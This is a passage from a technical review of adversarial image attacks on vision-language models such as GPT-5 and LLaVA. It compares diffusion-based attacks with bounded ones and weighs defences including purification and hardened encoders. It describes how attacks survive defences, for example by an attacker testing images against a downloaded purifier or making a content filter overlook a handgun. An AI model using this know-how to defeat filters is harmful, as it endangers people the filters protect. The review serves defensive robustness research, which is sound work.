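DiffAttack lowered accuracy on the birds to almost the same level, 18.0%, and it can alter plumage too. But it lowered accuracy further on the cars, to 14.1%, so there isn't the same reason to suspect that its success depends on birds. For both attacks, a check by somebody who knows sparrows would show whether the altered birds still match their labels.

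The same problem arises with VLMs, though less obviously. On the photograph of the piano, the older attack AnyAttack led GPT-5 to report an overlaid horse. Yao and colleagues point out a horse-like outline in that image, so GPT-5's answer was largely correct. The ordinary success rate counts it as a successful attack. The stealthy success rate excludes it because it contains the word "overlaid", so the warning-word check also happens to remove some correct answers. It wouldn't remove an answer that reported the horse without comment, which would also be partly right.

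PSI's giraffe pattern on the shoes is harder to classify. It is easy to see in the amplified picture, which deliberately exaggerates the change, but the classification depends on what people see at the real strength. If they see plain shoes, a VLM that describes a giraffe has made a mistake. If they see shoes with a giraffe print, "shoes with a giraffe print" is a fair answer and "a giraffe" is still wrong. If they see a giraffe, the attack has drawn one and "a giraffe" is correct.

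The scoring rules don't separate these cases, because neither requires the victim's answer to leave out the source's subject. In Yao and colleagues' test, the judge is told that an answer can score high even if it adds information, as long as the additions don't contradict the target's description. A related theme is enough to pass, so an accurate description of giraffe-print shoes might well count as a success when the target is a description of a giraffe. Guo and colleagues count any answer that names the target's main object, even if it also names the seagull on the beach.

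Visible target features are a bigger concern for diffusion attacks than for others, because their developers present semantic changes as a strength. Guo and colleagues describe their perturbations as semantic, and Yao and colleagues call their method semantic infusion. A change that looks more like the target should transfer better, since any competent model will recognise it, but people will also recognise it sooner. Without the mask, AdvDiffVLM's images showed what Guo and colleagues call obvious target features, and the success rate was slightly higher. Some of the extra successes may have been correct answers, since features of the target were visible in the images.

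Omissions are easier to judge. In Yao and colleagues' picture of a handgun, GPT-5 didn't recognise the gun. If viewers do recognise it, GPT-5 made an error, whatever else the attack added to the image. When an attack makes a content filter overlook a weapon, the omission causes the harm, and the false description is secondary.

Most of PSI's successes are probably still real errors rather than correct answers. Its LPIPS is low, the published examples look like their sources, and GPT-5 described the piano as a horse and a carriage, which no viewer would do. But the papers don't report what share of the successes are real errors, and that share is needed to judge a method without a pixel cap.

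### What a test on people would have to ask

A single question such as "does this image look realistic?" would mix up the four properties again. A viewer might call AdvDiff's images realistic because they look like photographs, and ObjectAdv's because they look like the particular photograph the viewer has just seen. The questions should be separate, and viewers should describe an image before they are told that it may contain a hidden object, such as a horse, because knowing this would bias their description.

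Viewers would first do the same task as the victim model, describing each image in 30 words. The same judge would then compare their descriptions with the target's by the same rule, which would give a human "success rate" for every attack. An attack has found an error only where the model's answer matches the target and the people's answers don't. If a victim matched the target on 78.6% of the images and the viewers did so on 10%, the share of images with a real error would be between 68.6% and 78.6%, depending on how much the two groups of images overlap. The descriptions would also show whether people still mention the source image's subject. If they all write "piano", the model's answer about a horse and carriage is clearly wrong.

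After that, the viewers could say whether anything about the picture looks odd, and what, which would show whether people notice the scene-level faults that GPT-5 listed. They would need to see an unlabeled mix of attack images, untouched photographs, photographs with ordinary compression, and photographs that went through the diffusion model with the guidance turned off. The last group is important because it helps separate the traces of the attack from the traces of Stable Diffusion.

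A third task would test whether people can find the target when they know what to look for. The experimenter would ask "Is there a horse in this picture?" about images attacked towards a horse and about images attacked towards something else. The second group is needed as a baseline because people who look for a horse in wood grain will sometimes find one.

Viewers should see the attack image beside its source and choose the altered one only at the end. This is the strictest test and the right one for the claim of invisibility, but it also needs the most answers. The standard error of a share near 50% is $0.5/\sqrt n$ for $n$ independent answers, so with 100 answers split evenly, the true share could be as high as 60%. By the formula above, people might then be noticing the change in a fifth of the images. With 1,600 answers, the limit falls to about 52.5%, or one image in twenty. Answers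 from the same person or about the same image aren't independent, so more would be needed in practice.

Viewers should see a random sample of everything the attack produced, including failures, at full size and with enough time to look closely. Plain, smooth source images should form a separate group, because PSI's worst visible marks appeared on a smooth surface. No viewer should see two versions of the same photograph before the side-by-side task. Bounded attacks at 16/255 should go through the same procedure, because both papers claim that diffusion images look better than images from bounded attacks, and so far the evidence comes from automated metrics.

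## What defences do to these images

A defender can clean an image before the VLM receives it, or harden the encoder that turns the image into features. Guo and colleagues tested cleaning against AdvDiffVLM, and Yao and colleagues tested both defences against PSI. Cleaning with a diffusion model lowers attack success the most, but in nearly all of these tests the attackers designed the attack without considering the defence.

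### How purification works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, the purifier in both teams' tests. The defender takes a finished diffusion model and treats every incoming image $x_{in}$ in the same way:

1. He adds noise to it, up to a shallow depth $t^*$, with the usual mixing formula.
2. He runs the ordinary denoising steps back to a clean image, without any guidance.
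3. He gives the result to the model in place of the original.

The method requires no assumptions about the attack or the model it protects, so it can defend an already trained classifier against unseen attacks.

Suppose the incoming image is a photograph $x$ plus an attacker's change $\eta$. After the first step it has become

$$x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,x+\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,\eta+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;\epsilon$$

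and the denoiser has to work out which part of this is picture and which part is noise. Guo and colleagues used a depth of 0.15. On a common noise schedule, $\bar\alpha_{t^*}$ is then about 0.79, so the noisy picture is 0.89 times the input plus 0.46 times the noise. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, where a change of 16/255 comes to 0.125, and the mixing shrinks it to 0.11. The noise on a single pixel is therefore about four times as large as the biggest change a bounded attack can make there.

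The added noise alone doesn't erase the attack, because a pattern that covers many pixels stands out when those pixels are averaged. Over a block of 8 by 8 pixels, the noise in the average is only $0.46/8\approx0.06$, so if the attacker has brightened the whole block by 0.11, the denoiser can still detect it. A checkerboard that brightens one pixel and darkens the next would be just as easy to detect for somebody who knew to look for it. But the denoiser was trained on photographs, where bright patches are common and pixel checkerboards are very rare, so it tends to keep the patch and remove the checkerboard.

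An image shaped by denoising should survive purification better than pixel noise does, since its changes already lie close to what a denoiser would produce. AdvDiffVLM's images should also benefit from its repeated passes, which act much like purification at a slightly greater depth (0.2 against 0.15). PSI runs only one pass, and its last adversarial changes go through hardly any further denoising, so a purifier can still remove them.

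The defender has to choose $t^*$ with care, because more noise destroys more of the attack but also more of the photograph.

### DiffPure against AdvDiffVLM

Guo and colleagues purified the images from their main comparison and asked the same models to describe them. The table gives success rates before and after. None of the unaltered photographs matched its target after purification, so chance matches don't inflate the figures.

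| | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | Img2LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA-CWA (bounded) | 51.8% → 2.6% | 47.8% → 2.2% | 89.5% → 4.0% | 40.6% → 1.5% |
| AdvDiffuser (diffusion) | 10.4% → 3.2% | 9.6% → 3.2% | 27.4% → 3.4% | 14.8% → 2.8% |
| AdvDiffVLM (diffusion) | 66.7% → 10.2% | 58.6% → 12.6% | 91.2% → 18.0% | 43.8% → 10.5% |

AdvDiffVLM keeps 15% to 24% of its successes and SIA-CWA only 4% to 5%, as expected from the argument above. On BLIP-2, however, AdvDiffVLM loses more percentage points than SIA-CWA (56.5 against 49.2) because it started with a higher success rate.

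Guo and colleagues describe a success rate above 10% as breaking DiffPure, though DiffPure also stopped about four out of five attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Neither figure shows whether the purified images are safe to use, because an attack can fail to produce its target and still spoil the answer, as AdvDiffVLM often did on GPT-4o. A defender who needs the model to recognise a handgun, for example, needs to know how often it names the gun after purification, which a targeted success rate doesn't measure.

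AdvDiffuser suggests that using a diffusion model does not by itself make adversarial images robust to defences. Its undefended success rates on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 were so low that the drop on those models means little, and it kept a larger share of its successes there than AdvDiffVLM did. UniDiffuser gives a clearer comparison, because it shares an encoder with the surrogates and all three attacks did well on it undefended. Purification cut AdvDiffuser's success rate on UniDiffuser from 88.9% to 4.5%, SIA-CWA's from 100% to 5.8% and AdvDiffVLM's from 100% to 22.4%. AdvDiffuser's images were as fragile as bounded ones, probably because its late changes go through hardly any denoising. Robustness seems to depend on whether enough denoising follows a change for the diffusion model to remove it.

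### Three defences on GPT-5

Yao and colleagues compared PSI with FOA, the strongest bounded attack in their experiments, under DiffPure and two defences that need much less computation, Gaussian smoothing and JPEG compression. Gaussian smoothing blurs the image by averaging each pixel with its neighbours, and JPEG compression discards fine detail to save space. They don't state how strongly they applied any of the three defences.

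| Defence | FOA, ASR | PSI, ASR | FOA, S-ASR | PSI, S-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 78.6% | 56.5% | 62.8% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 58.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% | 56.6% |
| JPEG compression | 61.9% | 64.9% | 48.9% | 56.7% |
| DiffPure | 19.7% | 34.2% | 14.7% | 29.6% |

They conclude that PSI degrades less than FOA under these defences. For ordinary success, the difference is large only under DiffPure, where PSI loses 44.4 points and FOA 56.1. Under JPEG compression the losses are almost equal (13.7 points for PSI and 13.9 for FOA), and under smoothing PSI loses slightly more (17.5 points against 17.1). PSI's stealthy success (success without a warning in the answer) falls less than FOA's, but only by 1.5 points under JPEG compression and 2.1 under smoothing. With about 1,000 images, differences that small could easily be chance, unlike the gap under DiffPure.

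Smoothing also makes GPT-5 less likely to give a warning when an attack succeeds. Without a defence, 15.8% of all PSI images succeeded but drew a warning. After smoothing, only 4.5% did. The blur seems to remove the traces that made GPT-5 suspicious, so most of the net loss in success comes from attacks that had already drawn a warning. Successes without a warning, which a user would not notice, fell by only 6.2 points, from 62.8% to 56.6%.

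The difference between the two types of attack under JPEG compression was much clearer in Guo and colleagues' earlier test, which measured the similarity between the victim model's answer and the target caption. On BLIP-2, the answer for an unaltered photograph scored 0.493, so an attack's effect is its gain over that score. JPEG compression at quality 50 removed 54% of SIA-CWA's gain and 14% of AdvDiffVLM's. DISCO, a network that reconstructs a clean picture from its input, removed 72% and 36% respectively, and DiffPure removed 87% and 60%.

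The most likely explanation for the different JPEG results is that bounded attacks improved. Like M-Attack, FOA matches random crops, and M-Attack's changes, when amplified, look like the target animal rather than static. Large, faint patterns like these can survive compression whether or not a diffusion model made them. FOA also kept 26% of its successes after DiffPure, compared with about 5% for SIA-CWA, although the victim models and success criteria differed. PSI kept 44%, so using a diffusion model still seems to help an attack survive purification, even where it adds little to transfer.

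A defender could also use purification to detect attacks, by asking the VLM to describe an image before and after purification and examining the image more closely if the descriptions disagree. On GPT-5, at least 44.4% of all PSI images matched the target before purification but not after, which is more than half of PSI's successes. Whether this check is practical depends on how often purification also changes the descriptions of harmless photographs, which neither team measured.

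### Random noise without the denoising

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested a simpler defence, in effect the first half of DiffPure. They added random noise to the input image and gave the result directly to LLaVA, with its ordinary CLIP encoder.

Their attacker has LLaVA's weights and gradients, which is far more access than the attackers in AdvDiffVLM and PSI have. He knows that the defender adds noise but not which noise, so he averages his objective over many noisy copies of the image while building the attack, so that it doesn't depend on one particular draw. Adding noise still raised LLaVA's scores under attack on captioning and visual question answering from near zero to about the level of models with hardened encoders. It hardly changed the scores on clean images.

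To explain this, Malik and colleagues measured image features inside the encoder. The features of an attacked image had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with those of the clean original, and adding noise raised this to 0.71. As the noise grew, attacked images also moved much further in feature space than clean ones. The researchers conclude that a bounded attack pushes an image into a fragile region away from ordinary pictures, and that noise moves it back out.

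If that explanation is right, noise should help less against diffusion-made images, whose changes lie closer to ordinary pictures. This is only a prediction, because the noise tests all used attacks with a pixel cap, not images from AdvDiffVLM or PSI. Malik and colleagues also tried adding warnings about possible tampering to the prompt, but this gave marginal gains without a hardened encoder.

### Training the encoder on attacks

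Adversarial training means attacking a model during its training and teaching it to answer correctly anyway. For every training image, an inner search finds the most damaging change within a pixel cap, and the training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the damage:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta;\,x+\delta)\Big]$$

FARE, the hardened CLIP encoder from Schlarmann and colleagues' *Robust CLIP*, is trained to minimise the squared distance between its features for the attacked image and the original CLIP's features for the clean one, $\|F_\theta(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2^2$. Because its features stay close to CLIP's, a defender can put it into an existing VLM without retraining the rest.

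The inner search covers only images inside the cap, so the training gives no assurance about images outside it. The FARE encoder in these tests has a cap of 4/255. AdvDiffVLM's images, with a typical change of about 17 brightness levels, are far outside that cap, as are bounded attacks at 16/255. Malik and colleagues found that FARE partly resisted targeted bounded attacks at 4/255 but that most of them succeeded at 8/255.

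Training with a much larger cap on pixel changes would not solve the problem. At a cap of 128/255, an attacker could turn any photograph into the same uniform grey, so the model would be trained to produce the features of a piano and of a seagull from the same grey picture. DiffAttack can change a pixel value by far more than 128/255 and still produce an image that looks like its source, so a cap wide enough to include that image would also include pictures that show nothing.

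Yao and colleagues tested PSI on BLIP-2 with the FARE encoder. They don't report results for BLIP-2 with its ordinary encoder, so the closest comparison is MiniGPT-4, which takes its image-processing parts from BLIP-2.

| | MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2 with FARE | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (bounded) | 8.9% | 0.3% | 3% |
| SSA-CWA (bounded) | 12.6% | 0.6% | 5% |
| AdvDiffVLM (diffusion) | 29.1% | 14.2% | 49% |
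| M-Attack (bounded) | 82.4% | 53.2% | 65% |
| FOA (bounded) | 84.7% | 54.4% | 64% |
| PSI (diffusion) | 85.1% | 64.3% | 76% |

Every attack succeeds less often, and PSI loses the smallest share of its success. Yao and colleagues think this is probably because PSI's changes differ fundamentally from the pixel changes that the encoder saw in training. The table only partly supports this explanation. AdvDiffVLM's changes are also unrestricted, yet it loses a larger share than M-Attack and FOA. It keeps far more of its success than AttackVLM and SSA-CWA, which also compare whole images. Crops and a diffusion model each seem to help against a hardened encoder, much as they help with transfer, and PSI uses both.

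FARE is also no longer the strongest encoder a defender can choose. Malik and colleagues compared encoders in LLaVA by CIDEr, which measures how well a caption agrees with human-written ones. Under their strongest bounded attack at 8/255, LLaVA averaged 1.1 with the ordinary CLIP, 13.0 with FARE, and 41.6 with an encoder adversarially trained from the start on a huge collection of captioned images. On clean images, that encoder scored 96.1, closer than FARE's 87.6 to the ordinary CLIP's 100.3. Adversarially training the rest of LLaVA as well raised the score under attack slightly, to 43.5. The same training with an ordinary CLIP encoder lowered the clean score to 54.8 and the score under attack to zero. None of these comparisons includes an unrestricted attack, so it is unclear whether the better encoder would also do better against PSI.

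### Attackers who expect the defence

Guo et al. and Yao et al. purified images from attackers who had not planned for purification. Nie et al. tested their own defence, DiffPure, against an attacker who could compute gradients through the whole denoising process, which the adjoint method made practical. DiffPure still did better than adversarial training, often by a large margin, but those tests were on image classifiers, so they don't show how well a purifier would protect a VLM against an informed attacker.

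Secrecy offers little protection, because an attacker who can't query the victim model can still download a purifier, run images through it and check which ones still fool open models. The rates of 10.2% for AdvDiffVLM on BLIP-2 and 34.2% for PSI on GPT-5 are therefore better read as lower bounds than as estimates of what a prepared attacker would achieve. Newer attacks on VLMs, such as the one in *PureProof*, are designed to withstand purification.

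JPEG compression and smoothing left about four fifths of PSI's successes in place, even when the attacker had not prepared for them. Random noise remained effective against an attacker who expected it, but Malik and colleagues say the gains don't extend to one who has full access and adapts the attack to the defence. They therefore recommend it only as a practical measure against less informed attackers.

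Of the defences, hardened encoders have the best evidence against attackers who know about the defence. Malik and colleagues gave the attacker the gradients of the complete model, including the hardened encoder, and the better encoders still kept a good part of their performance. Those tests covered changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. For unrestricted images, the evidence comes from attackers who used ordinary CLIP encoders as surrogates, and an attacker who expected a hardened encoder could add one to the surrogates.
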